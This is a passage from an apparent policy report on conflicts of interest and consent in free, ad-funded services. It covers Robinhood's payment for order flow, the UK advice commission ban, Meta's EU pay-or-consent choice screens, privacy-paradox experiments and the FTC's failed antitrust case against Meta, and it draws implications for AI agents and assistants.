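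Robinhood agreed to a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Payment for order flow remained legal, as long as brokers disclose it and don't let it interfere with getting customers a good price. About four years later, Global Trading's *Robinhood hit with US$45m SEC fine as market maker payments surge* reported that Robinhood's income from these payments was growing fast.

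### Why the SEC could calculate the cost

US brokers owe their customers a duty of "best execution", which means trying to get the most favorable terms reasonably available. This duty derives partly from the duty of loyalty in the common law of agency, which requires someone acting for another person to act only in that person's interest. To meet the duty of best execution, brokers must also check their results regularly and rigorously. Robinhood breached it partly by not comparing its prices with competitors' until October 2018. Investment advisers such as Schwab's also owe their clients a duty of loyalty.

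No comparable US rule covers a general AI agent that books a hotel or picks a washing machine. Consumer law forbids the provider from deceiving the user but doesn't require it to look for the best terms. A provider could promise in its contract to look for them. An agent that gives personal investment advice may fall under the existing rules for advisers.

Record-keeping is less of an obstacle. Brokers keep details of every trade, and AI providers can log every conversation and every step an agent takes. AI providers can also rerun a request with the sponsored items removed to see whether the recommendation changes, which is impossible with a human adviser. But outsiders usually can't see the logs, which are hard to interpret without the instructions the model was following. Robinhood similarly kept no record of when it deleted its page on payment for order flow or who approved the deletion.

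The benchmark is the hardest part to reproduce. Anyone can compare a share trade with the best public price at that moment, because one share of a company is as good as another. They can check an agent's purchase of a particular flight or refrigerator model in nearly the same way, by looking up what it cost elsewhere. But there is no such benchmark for advice on which refrigerator to buy, or whether to repair the old one.

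Most of what AI agents do has no public benchmark, so it looks more like Schwab's case than Robinhood's. There is no public figure for the right amount of cash in a portfolio, so the SEC relied on Schwab's internal analysis to show that the company knew the cash was costing clients money. Without that analysis, the case would have been much harder to make. A rule that punishes providers only for ignoring their own tests may therefore encourage them not to test. The best-execution duty avoids this problem because failing to check is itself a violation.

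### Paying a fee doesn't remove the conflict

Free investing saved many people money. Someone who bought $100 of shares from a broker charging $5 lost 5% before the price moved. Robo-advisers' fees are much smaller, and some companies waive them for people with little to invest. According to Schwab's comparison, Fidelity's service is free for accounts under $25,000 and costs 0.35% a year above that, so larger accounts probably help pay for smaller ones, much as paying subscribers do for free users of AI.

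Charging clients directly also has problems, and the best evidence of them comes from Britain. Its Retail Distribution Review banned the commissions advisers earned on products they recommended and raised professional standards (Investment Executive, *Market for advice improving, but slowly*). Most of the rules took effect at the end of 2012, and from then on clients had to pay for advice directly.

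*Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020), by the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that advisers charged an average of 2.4% of the amount invested for initial advice and 0.8% a year for ongoing advice. Firms that offered both one-off and ongoing services placed more than 90% of new clients in the ongoing one. The FCA worried that some of these clients were paying for a service they didn't need. So advisers had lost one reason to give biased advice but still had another, since they earned more from clients who kept paying.

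Paying for advice didn't make clients watchful either. Many didn't know how much their advice cost, and they judged its value by how well their investments had done. Firms told the FCA that they lost fewer than 5% of their regular clients a year to rivals. Services that charged 1% a year didn't have noticeably different features from those that charged 0.5%. A price of zero may reduce scrutiny, but a price that people rarely notice seems to have much the same effect.

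### Did small savers lose out?

The main worry about the British ban was that people with modest savings would lose access to advice. There were about 35,000 advisers in 2012 and 36,400 at the end of 2019, so the figures don't show a collapse. The share of adults who took advice rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020, but both surveys came years after the ban, so they can't show its effect.

Advice went mostly to wealthier people. The average client had more than £150,000 under advice, and 40% of firms set a formal minimum for new clients. Among people with at least £10,000 to invest, 54% had received no professional support in the past year.

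Cost is part of the reason. Firms said that taking on a new client cost them about £1,000, mostly in staff time. At the average rates, a client with £10,000 would pay £240 at the start and £80 a year after that, so a firm would need more than nine years to recover the £1,000. Under the commission system, savers had paid for advice through the products they bought, without a separate bill.

The ban didn't necessarily cause the gap. Two-thirds of those who might have benefited from advice but hadn't taken it said they didn't need it. Automated advice was also available for about 0.8% a year in total charges, compared with 1.9% for a human adviser, yet only 1.3% of adults had used it. Many wanted to talk to a person or distrusted brands they hadn't heard of.

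A similar ban on commissions for AI agents would probably do less harm to people who use them lightly, because adding a user costs a provider almost nothing and subscribers could cover much of the running cost. It would matter more for agents that work for hours at a time, because without commissions providers might offer those only to people who can pay, as British advisers largely do.

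## Meta's pay-or-consent choice: what agreement means when the service is free

In November 2023, Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union either to pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads, or to use the free version and consent to Meta's use of their personal data to personalize ads. Critics call this "pay or consent". The dispute is about whether someone who picks the free version has really agreed to the tracking, and European law has an unusually detailed test for that.

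### When consent counts as free

Under the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The person must express it through a statement or a clear action, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. "Freely given" means the person has a genuine choice and doesn't feel compelled to agree.

*Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) compares the ways websites ask visitors for permission to track them. These differ mainly in what visitors must do or pay to refuse.

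| What the website offers | What refusing costs | How regulators see it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept tracking or leave | Access to the site | The European Data Protection Board, a body of national privacy regulators, considers it illegal |
| Accept or refuse, as on an ordinary cookie banner | Nothing | It gives people a free choice |
| Accept, pay or leave | A fee | Regulators in Austria, Denmark, France and Germany have signaled that they accept it if the price is reasonable |

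The Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* introduced the paid option in 2018, and *Der Spiegel* in Germany and *Le Monde* in France followed. As of early 2024, no regulator had said precisely what a reasonable price was. Privacy activists argue that the price should cover only the advertising revenue a publisher loses by not tracking the reader.

Suppose a publisher earns €1 a month from a reader with personalized ads and 60 cents with ordinary ones. A fee of 40 cents would make up for the lost tracking. If the publisher removed all ads, it would need to charge €1 to make up the loss. But it might make the most profit by charging €5, because the few readers who would pay to avoid tracking may dislike it enough to pay that much. The word "reasonable" doesn't specify which of these prices the publisher may charge.

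Consent must also be informed. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), cites a 2020 EU Court of Justice ruling that people must be able to easily work out what their consent will lead to. The Data Protection Board applied this to large platforms in its Opinion 08/2024 on "consent or pay" models. It wrote that companies have a duty to tell users about background data processing that users may not be aware of.

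### How Meta's offer changed

The case began with a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority, which prohibited Meta from combining people's data from different sources without their consent. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case (C-252/21) in July 2023. According to Fortune (2024), the ruling meant that Meta had to get consent before tailoring ads to users' online activity, which threatened its business model. Meta responded with the subscription. According to Belga News Agency's *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices*, Meta vice president Tim Lamb argued that the same ruling allowed companies to offer a subscription as the alternative to consent.

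A second law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), then restricted Meta further. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. A gatekeeper must offer a less personalized but equivalent version of its service to users who don't let it combine their data across services.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Meta offers a paid version without ads and a free version with personalized ads |
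| July 2024 | The Commission publishes a preliminary finding that this breaches the DMA |
| November 2024 | Meta adds "less personalized ads", also free, for users who first choose ads |
| April 2025 | The Commission fines Meta €200 million over the original offer |
| June 2025 | Meta makes minor changes, and the Commission warns of daily fines |
| January 2026 | Meta starts showing users revised choice screens |
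| March 2026 | Users can no longer dismiss the screens without choosing |

According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the Commission fined Meta because users could only accept full personalization or pay to avoid ads, and neither option was the less personalized equivalent that the law requires. The decision therefore doesn't establish that charging for privacy is always wrong. It applies to gatekeepers, whereas a newspaper or a small AI company only has to satisfy the GDPR.

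The €200 million fine was small for a company of Meta's size. Euronews (2026) put Meta's 2024 revenue at about €150 billion, so the fine equalled about half a day's revenue. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual revenue, which would have been around €15 billion. The threat of daily fines may have mattered more, since a company can't dismiss a growing fine as a cost of doing business as easily as a single one. RTÉ reported that the Commission warned of daily fines after Meta said it would make only limited changes. By December 2025 Meta had committed to the new choice.

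Meta has appealed against the fine. According to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025), the company argues that the Commission wrongly assessed the version without ads, misinterpreted an earlier EU judgment and ignored the views of data protection authorities. The last argument has some merit, because several of those authorities had said they could accept a paid alternative. But they were applying the GDPR to publishers, while the Commission was applying a stricter law to a gatekeeper.

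### A free option that few people reached

The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) described the January 2026 version as the first effective choice Meta's social networks had given users between sharing all their data and sharing less. Meta had offered less personalized ads since November 2024, but the design of the screens largely explains why that earlier option did not count as an effective choice.

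In the 2024 version, users first chose between paying and seeing ads. They then saw a screen with the message that they were "all set", and could choose between personalized and less personalized ads only after that. BEUC thinks it highly likely that the vast majority never reached this second choice. It gives no count, but telling people they have finished encourages them to stop.

Meta has removed that screen, and everyone who chooses ads must now also choose which kind. BEUC still objects to the order of the choices, because someone who wants to limit tracking may pay for the version without ads on the first screen before learning that a later screen offers a free option with less tracking. People who saw the 2024 screens also start with their earlier setting, which for most was personalized ads. They may have that setting only because they never reached the choice, so keeping it is weak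 evidence of what they want.

The less personalized version also interrupts users with ad breaks. BEUC argues, correctly, that having less data about someone doesn't oblige Meta to interrupt them. Meta more likely uses the breaks to recover lost revenue. If a less personalized ad earns half as much, Meta needs to show twice as many, or make people watch them, to earn the same amount. The breaks are then a burden on users who refuse, and they raise the same problem as a fee. The Commission and the Data Protection Board state in joint guidelines that the alternative should not differ in "performance, experience and conditions of access", and ad breaks seem hard to reconcile with that.

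Meta (2026) maintains that its choice screens are neutral and that the free option with less personalized ads "goes far above and beyond what is required" by the DMA. It argues that the subscription was already an equivalent alternative, because subscribers get the same Facebook and Instagram without ads. But the wording on the screens is less balanced than Meta claims. Meta warns users there that less personalized ads will be "less related to your interests" and that breaks may interrupt browsing. BEUC found that the screens describe personalized ads only in positive terms and never mention how Meta tracks people to produce them.

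The screens also offer the service "free of charge with ads". Under EU guidance on consumer law, calling a product free may mislead people if the company doesn't adequately explain how it will use their data. In September 2025 Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice whether advertising an online service as free while exploiting users' data misleads consumers. The answer could affect any AI provider that calls its basic plan "free". In Hüttel's streaming experiments, participants judged ads to be less of a burden when the service cost nothing, which suggests that the label matters.

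### Is a fee a fair alternative?

The case for allowing a fee is that the service costs money to run. If tracking funds it, people who refuse tracking are asking to use the service while contributing less than other users, and a fee lets them contribute in another way. Without that option, a publisher might lose so much revenue from refusals that it put everything behind a paywall, which would leave people with little money worse off. On this view, the choice between paying a fee and accepting tracking is as free as most choices people make in shops.

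Opponents answer that the fee puts pressure on people who can't easily afford it, so that only the better-off have a real choice. The fees also add up, since refusing tracking on 20 websites that each charge €3 a month would cost €720 a year. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues expect people who care about privacy to limit themselves to a few publishers.

Their price data strengthen the opponents' case. Using records of 325 million ads from a European ad exchange, including ads from two of Germany's largest publishers, they found that the fee for avoiding tracking exceeded what a publisher earned from ads shown to a user who accepted it. A publisher would therefore make more money if a typical reader paid, even if it then showed them no ads. Publishers may have a partial defense, since people who pay probably read more than average and so would have seen more ads. But some of the fee appears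 to be an extra charge for privacy rather than compensation for lost revenue.

Many publishers also bundle privacy with other things, such as a page without ads or extra articles. A reader who doesn't mind ads but does mind tracking has to buy the whole package. Meta's original offer had this problem too, because users could refuse personalized ads only by paying for a version with no ads. The free option with less personalized ads lets them reduce personalization without paying to remove ads.

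### How many people agree

Hardly anyone refuses tracking when refusing costs money. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues examined 517 days of data from a large German publisher with millions of daily users and found that about 99% of visitors who stayed on the site accepted tracking. Traffic at nine German publishers did not decline after they introduced the choice between paying and being tracked.

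When refusing tracking means paying, a 99% consent rate does not show that 99% of users approve of being tracked. Judging approval requires the consent rate when refusing is free. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues estimate that a publisher can earn 16.4% more with the paid option than with a banner that allows free refusal, because it can track more people. That estimate allows a rough calculation of how many people would refuse if they didn't have to pay.

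If a publisher earns €100 with nearly everyone tracked, it would earn €100 ÷ 1.164, or about €86, with the banner. The people who refuse account for the missing €14, which gives:

share who refuse = 14% ÷ share of revenue lost on each person who refuses

If an untracked reader brings in half as much as a tracked one, about 28% of readers refuse tracking when refusing is free. If an untracked reader brings in nothing, 14% do. The real figure is probably above 14%, since ordinary ads still earn something. This calculation leaves out income from fees and depends on the researchers' own estimate, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. It suggests that of every 100 readers who accept tracking when the alternative is a fee, between 14 and 30 would refuse if refusing were free.

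The calculation shows that the 99% isn't evidence that people are happy with tracking. A company that wants to know how its users feel about data collection should look at what they choose when both options cost the same. Those people weren't necessarily forced into their choice, though. Most people would also take a free newspaper over one that costs €3, and nobody concludes that the price forced them to.

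The chocolate experiments give another reason for doubt. Under pay-or-consent, only the tracked version is free, so any special attraction to "free" increases the number of people who accept tracking. Some users who would think a private version worth an extra €3 may never compare the two.

### Privacy for pizza

Even when refusing is free, people may not act on their views about privacy. The best-known demonstration is a field experiment that Athey, Catalini and colleagues report in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026; first version 2017). They built it into the release of digital wallets to thousands of students, part of a project MIT launched in 2014 to encourage its undergraduates to experiment with Bitcoin.

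The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them pizza in return. That small incentive sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Students also chose between wallets that differed in how well they protected users from surveillance by companies, the public and the government. The researchers randomized the order of the wallets, and the order affected which one students chose, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up private data.

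Susan Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy", though they express frustration at losing it. They may not care much about privacy and say they do because it sounds good, or they may care but give it little attention when choosing.

The pizza result alone isn't enough to choose between these explanations. Students gave up other people's email addresses for their own lunch, and they may not have considered a fellow student's address very private in the first place. The wallet result is better evidence because the choice affected the students themselves. If they had strong preferences and had compared the options carefully, the order would have made little difference. It could have mattered because they cared too little to read on, or because they assumed the first option was fine.

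The effect of the irrelevant information is clearer evidence of low attention. Reassurance about privacy wouldn't matter to someone who doesn't care about it, so the effect suggests that students did care but didn't check whether the reassurance was relevant. This is a problem for consent, because a provider can reassure users more easily than it can change what it does with their data.

Athey and colleagues found that telling people about the privacy trade-offs did not make them less likely to act against their stated preferences. They concluded that "notice and choice", the usual approach of informing people and letting them decide, is unlikely to work. The questions in the chocolate experiment may have worked better because they made students compare the options rather than just read about them.

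### Not knowing what the harm will be

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, offers a third explanation in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), arguing that people give up data because they can't tell what harm will come of it. A person who hands over an email address for a pizza knows what the pizza is worth, but not who will hold the address in five years or what that holder will do with it.

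Many economists have instead blamed temptation, arguing that people want the immediate reward and give too little weight to later costs. Cofone ran an online field experiment to test this explanation against uncertainty. People who expect to give in to temptation should want to commit themselves in advance, like a dieter who doesn't keep cookies at home, while people who are uncertain should want the flexibility to change their decision when they learn more. Participants valued flexibility over commitment, which supports the uncertainty explanation.

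A weakness of the test is that a preference for flexibility doesn't rule out temptation, because people don't always foresee that they will give in. A dieter who expects to resist the cookies has no reason to keep them out of the house. The preference does suggest that people want to be able to reconsider, and Cofone uses it to argue for clearer disclosure of how companies use data and for a right to have data erased later.

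Earlier experiments that Cofone reviews show how much the value people place on privacy depends on whether they must pay to keep it or are paid to give it up. In one, people wanted on average 5.47 times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. The ratio for other goods is typically about 2.9.

Someone might pay at most €2 a month to avoid tracking but want about €11 to accept it. They would accept tracking if a company charged €5 to avoid it, but refuse if the company offered them €5 to allow it. Their choice therefore depends on whether the law treats the data as belonging to them or to the company. A survey by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor found this pattern for ads based on people's online behavior. Most people in one group wouldn't pay a dollar to avoid such ads, and most in another group wouldn't accept a dollar to allow them.

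Some evidence does suggest that people have only weak preferences for privacy. In an experiment with two otherwise identical online stores, one asked for more sensitive information than the other. Participants tended to buy from whichever was cheaper, and when the prices were equal they showed no preference. They may not have noticed that the stores asked for different information, or may have thought that giving it would do them no harm.

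Together, these studies suggest that most people care about privacy somewhat, though less than they claim, and that small design details determine what they do. An extra click, a worse description or an inherited default on Meta's screens can therefore produce millions of "consents" that a different layout would not have.

### Conversations with an AI

Since December 2025 Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads in many countries. These conversations can reveal more than a browsing history. A browser may record that someone visited a page about divorce, while a chat may include the reasons for the divorce, their finances and their relatives' opinions.

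Only the user can respond to a consent screen, so the sister has not agreed to anything. As in the MIT pizza study, the information also concerns someone other than the person giving it up, and the study suggests that people give up their friends' data for very little.

The DMA may not help much here. According to Meta, the Commission has designated it a gatekeeper for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and its advertising business. A separate AI app isn't on that list, although an assistant built into a listed service might fall under the DMA's rules. An AI provider with no designated service has no duty under the DMA to offer a less personalized equivalent.

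Such an equivalent is also harder to define for an agent. Facebook can show someone their friends' posts without using their data for ads. An agent that books a trip needs the traveler's dates, budget and passport details, and it works better if it remembers that they hate early flights. A sensible rule would separate the uses of this data, so that the agent could use the budget to find a hotel but not pass it on to the part of the company that sells ads.

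Withdrawing consent is less effective for model training than for personalized ads. If a user withdraws consent to ads, the company can stop using the data the next day. But once it has trained a model on a conversation, deleting the conversation doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The user can prevent future use but can't fully take back what they have given, and Cofone's participants valued being able to take data back. Leaving on a default setting that permits training also isn't consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear action. A company that relies on the default needs another legal basis.

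### Does paying buy privacy?

A company that charges a subscription can still earn more by also using its customers' data, and payment alone doesn't prevent this, even though people might reasonably expect a paid service not to need their data. Cofone observes that users of both free and paid digital products typically agree to let providers collect their information and make money from it.

Meta's subscribers see no ads, and Meta states that it doesn't combine their data across Facebook and Instagram to personalize ads or use data from third parties for ads. These commitments cover only advertising, so Meta could still collect as much data for other purposes. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues note that publishers, too, can sell "less tracking" instead of none. Paying may even reveal more, since a subscriber usually has to log in and provide payment details, while someone reading for free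 might do neither.

The same applies to AI plans. A provider can show ads next to a conversation, use the conversation to target ads elsewhere, train a model on it, or store it for years. A subscription may end only one of these practices. ChatGPT Go subscribers pay and still see ads. Someone who wants privacy has to check the terms for each practice, and few people read terms that closely for a service they have already decided to buy.

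A provider could instead sell privacy on its own, and for AI the price might be very low. On the figures given earlier, ads brought OpenAI about eight cents per user per month. A fee that only replaced that revenue would be at most eight cents a month, and less if people who refused personalization still saw ordinary ads. The amount is higher for users who actually see ads, but even at ten times that figure, the cost of processing the payment would take up much of the fee. At this level of revenue, letting people refuse for free would cost the provider little more than charging them. If AI advertising becomes as profitable as Meta's, each refusal will cost the provider much more, and it will have the same reason as Meta to make refusing expensive or hard to find.

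## FTC v. Meta: antitrust law where the price is zero

Users who dislike what a free service takes from them can leave if a better alternative exists. Antitrust (competition) law exists to preserve such alternatives. But courts developed its main tools for goods with prices, and those tools don't work when users pay nothing. The most thorough attempt to adapt them came in a lawsuit that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Meta at the end of 2020 and lost in November 2025.

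### Five percent of zero

A court usually can't tell whether a company is a monopoly until it decides which products compete with each other. The standard method is the hypothetical monopolist test. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained it in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) using pencils. Suppose one company made all the pencils. If it would make the most money by charging about 5% more than the competitive price, pencils are a market of their own. If too many people would switch to pens, the market includes both.

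When a service is free, 5% of its price is zero. The economist David Evans wrote in *Multisided Platforms, Dynamic Competition and the Assessment of Market Power* (2016) that the test doesn't work on free products without significant modification.

One modification replaces the price with something users do give up, such as time spent on ads. Suppose a single company owns a group of video apps that show 10 minutes of ads per hour, and it raises that by 5%, to 10.5 minutes. If people watched 100 hours in total before the increase, the apps showed 1,000 minutes of ads. If viewing then falls to 96 hours, they show 1,008 minutes and the company gains, but if it falls to 95 hours, they show 997.5 minutes and the company loses. Assuming that advertisers pay the same for each minute, the increase is profitable as long as viewing falls by less than about 4.8%. If the increase is profitable, the group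 is a market; otherwise, the court adds the next closest substitute and repeats the exercise.

A court can also ask about a small fall in quality or a small increase in data collection, but these are harder to measure. For example, nobody can say whether an app that starts recording its users' location has made a change equivalent to a 5% or a 50% price increase.

### Do users pay with attention?

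The legal scholar John Newman has argued that antitrust law should cover free services because users give attention and data in exchange for them. US law lets people sue for antitrust damages only if their "business or property" was harmed, so Newman (2016) examined whether attention and information count as property. MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026) reported on a similar claim by Facebook users, who are trying to revive a lawsuit alleging that a monopoly let Facebook obtain their data without compensating them.

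Newman's *Antitrust in Attention Markets* describes attention markets as the largest part of the modern economy that antitrust regulators have overlooked. More recently, Newman (2026) surveyed areas of law from property to tax and concluded that they have systematically favored businesses that extract attention. If that is right, free, ad-funded services spread partly because of legal choices, not just because users wanted them.

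In *Blind Spot*, Columbia law professor Tim Wu (2019) starts from the premise that attention is scarce. He describes companies such as Facebook and Google as brokers that attract attention by offering something to the public and then resell that attention to advertisers. He proposes treating time as the currency of these markets. To decide whether Google Maps and the navigation app Waze compete, an agency would ask whether people substitute time on one for time on the other, and whether streaming video competes for the same time.

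Auer (2022), in *Attention Markets*, quotes tests suggested by Newman and Wu and argues that neither works. Newman would ask whether a monopolist would increase the time or space given to ads, or make them more distracting. Wu would ask whether people would put up with a five-second ad before a map on their phone if it stayed there for a year. Auer objects that such tests leave out the advertisers. More ads on YouTube would increase the supply of advertising space, which would tend to lower its price. In the example above, if the price of an ad minute fell by 5%, the company would gain nothing even if every user stayed. Someone applying the test could then conclude that users had good alternatives when they might have none.

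Auer's other main objection is that nobody knows how much advertising a competitive market would produce. In an ordinary competitive market, prices should end up close to costs. For a business that serves both users and advertisers, economic theory predicts how much total profit competition would leave, but not how it would divide the burden between the two groups. A court therefore doesn't know what level of advertising to add 5% to.

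Counting only what users give up is also risky, because a rule that reduces advertising income may leave people with fewer ads but a worse product. Evans observes that these businesses earn their profits from a group other than their users, which is a reason to look at both groups before deciding that anyone is worse off.

These objections weaken the numerical tests more than they weaken the idea that attention is a cost. Newman accepts that the attention test will often be impractical, and would usually rely instead on what US courts call practical indicia, such as what products do and which companies see each other as rivals. Auer replies that this gives judges too much discretion, since any two apps are similar in some ways and different in others.

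Attention also has no common unit. Five seconds of advertising matters more to someone looking for a hospital than to someone scrolling in bed, and people differ in how much they mind ads. In *What is the Value of Attention?*, Orrenius (2026) measured this variation in a mobile game whose players could watch ads as a form of payment. Their willingness to do so varied between people and over the day, and was most sensitive to price in the evening. Advertisers paid more to reach the players least likely to watch ads this way. A company with detailed records can therefore estimate what attention is worth within one app, but the figure differs by person and hour, and a court would need one that applied across a whole market.

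### The market the FTC alleged

The FTC claimed that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. It put only four apps in this market: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. It argued that Meta had protected its monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014. The agency had allowed both purchases at the time.

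Meta answered that it competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. Its apps had changed a great deal since the purchases. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, mainly short ones by strangers that an AI system picked.

### Had the apps become worse?

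Facebook and Instagram have always been free in the United States, so the FTC couldn't point to a price increase. It argued instead that Meta had made the apps worse, which amounts to raising the price.

Part of the FTC's evidence was that the share of posts in Facebook's mobile feed that were ads tripled between 2014 and 2022. Judge James Boasberg accepted that users dislike ads but not that the increase had harmed them. He reasoned that the ads had become more relevant, since a growing share of people bought something because of them, and that Meta would have shown this many ads earlier if that had been profitable.

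That reasoning fits poorly with another part of the judgment, which describes how Meta introduces new features with few or no ads, waits for people to adopt them, and then adds more ads. Meta starts with fewer ads than people would tolerate in order to attract users, so a later increase may mean only that users have settled in. AI providers that are just starting to sell advertising could do the same, and Boasberg's reasoning would make it hard to treat the later increase as evidence of market power.

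Boasberg also thought the harm from ads was small. When Facebook showed a group of users no ads, they spent 7% more time on it. Meta estimated that cutting ads by 80% would make teenagers use Facebook 3% more often. In Europe, fewer than one user in 10,000 had bought the ad-free subscription, although it cost only €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps. Boasberg contrasted this with Netflix, which charges $17.99 a month for its ad-free version.

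Few Europeans pay for Facebook without ads, but as with fees for avoiding tracking, that doesn't show that few mind the ads. Netflix subscribers pay for films and shows as well as for the absence of ads, while Facebook users get everything except the absence of ads for free.

The 7% figure also shows that the test's result depends heavily on what the 5% refers to. If the effect of ads is proportional, 5% more of them would reduce time on Facebook by about a third of one percent, far less than the 4.8% at which the increase would stop being profitable. Facebook alone would then count as a market, without even Instagram. But Meta could already add more ads and presumably had reasons not to, such as lower prices from advertisers. Boasberg instead asked whether a monopolist would make the apps about 5% worse overall. That could drive away far more people than 5% more ads, but nobody had measured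 the effect.

The FTC also relied on Meta's surveys, in which users' opinion of Facebook and Instagram had fallen over the years. Boasberg found that the surveys mostly measured the company's reputation. Scores rose when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised to give away much of his wealth, and they differed widely between countries where the apps were identical.

Finally, the FTC argued that Meta had neglected posts from friends, which users said they wanted more of. Meta had experimented with showing some users 20% more of these posts and others 20% fewer, and the time they spent on Facebook barely changed. When it withheld Reels, its short videos, from some Instagram users, those who still had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than those who didn't. Boasberg concluded that Meta was giving people what they wanted, even if they said otherwise in surveys.

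Users' behavior is the right evidence for whether a change would drive them away, but it is less reliable evidence of whether the change made them better off. Someone can spend an extra hour watching videos and regret it. The court largely treated time spent on the apps as a measure of benefit. That would be an even bigger mistake with an AI agent, since a good one saves its user time.

Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years earlier, but acknowledged that the apps might still be worse than they would have been with more competition. That is hard to prove directly because nobody can observe the more competitive world. The FTC had no benchmark like the competitors' prices that the SEC used against Robinhood.

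Meta also shows more ads to users it predicts will tolerate them. The FTC called this price discrimination and took it as a sign of monopoly. Boasberg replied that cinemas offering student discounts also price discriminate, and few of them are monopolies. An AI provider could similarly show more sponsored items to the users who react to them least.

### Where people went instead

With no direct proof of monopoly, the case depended on whether TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market. Boasberg considered the best single piece of evidence to be an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and recorded how long they used each app on their phones. For four weeks, some received $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they reduced that use by about two-thirds.

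List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its previous share of people's phone time. If someone had spent 10% of their phone time on YouTube and gave it 10% of the freed time, the ratio is 1, and they were doing more of what they usually did. A higher ratio suggests that the app is a substitute.

| App people turned to | Ratio when paid to use Facebook less | Ratio when paid to use Instagram less |
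|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat, which the FTC included in the market, came below the two apps it left out. Bans and technical failures pointed the same way:

| Event | What happened to use of other apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube fails for 90 minutes, 2018 | Time on Facebook rises 7% |
| India bans TikTok, 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook is up more than 60% and on Instagram 150%, against no change and about 25% in a comparison group built from other countries |
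| Meta's apps fail for several hours, 2021 | TikTok gains the most time, followed by YouTube |
| TikTok goes offline in the US for half a day, January 2025 | Time on Instagram rises 58–72% and on Facebook 10–12% |

Boasberg conceded that none of this evidence tests a 5% increase. Bans and failures remove a product altogether. List's payment of $4 an hour was also large, about $120 a month for someone who uses Instagram for an hour a day. The experiment shows where people go when an app becomes very costly to use, but not how many would leave if it became slightly worse. Boasberg still found the pattern convincing, partly because Meta had spent about $4 billion on Reels in one year to keep up with TikTok. The FTC offered no measurements of its own to counter it.

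The FTC argued that the evidence was misleading because of the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 case about the packaging material. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look like serious competition. If Meta had already loaded its apps with ads, people's willingness to switch to TikTok might show only how bad they had become. Boasberg answered that ads affect use too little to explain so much switching, and that the FTC hadn't shown Meta's ad levels to be excessive. The first answer is better, though it covers only ads and not, for example, weak privacy. The second nearly assumes the result, because the switching evidence was supposed to help decide whether Meta was a monopoly.

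Before the lawsuit, the FTC's economic expert, Scott Hemphill, had worked with Wu and a Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, on a presentation urging the authorities to investigate the company. Boasberg doubted that Hemphill had weighed the evidence objectively, but still addressed his arguments.

The court measured market shares mainly by time spent, as Wu had proposed for attention markets. Meta had about 30% of a market that included TikTok and YouTube. By Hemphill's count, it had 54% when only TikTok was added to the FTC's four apps, still below the 65% or more that US courts generally require for a monopoly. The measure Wu proposed thus helped defeat the kind of case he had called for. Time is an imperfect measure even here, because it takes longer to watch a video than to look at a photo, so measuring time overstates the importance of video apps.

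### The appeal

Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial. He reasoned that the law allows the agency to seek injunctions only against current or imminent violations. He did not decide whether personal social networking was a separate market in 2020, when the FTC sued. A five-year case can therefore fail because the market changed before trial.

The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. In Koenig (2026), *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*, observers said the ruling would be difficult to challenge. According to Law360's timeline of the case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the agency argued in May that the relevant date for deciding whether Meta was a monopoly was when it sued, and more than two dozen state attorneys general supported it. The FTC could win on this question of law without overturning Boasberg's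 findings about TikTok, but it would still have to show that Meta was a monopoly in 2020.

Meta responded in August that the FTC's reading of the law was unprecedented (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). It also stressed that little of its feeds now comes from friends (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October, the FTC was still trying to revive the case before the appeals court (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

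### Antitrust and AI assistants

A price of zero doesn't rule out a monopoly case. In 2024 another judge on the same court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, which is also free to users. Both sides have appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they had jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026.

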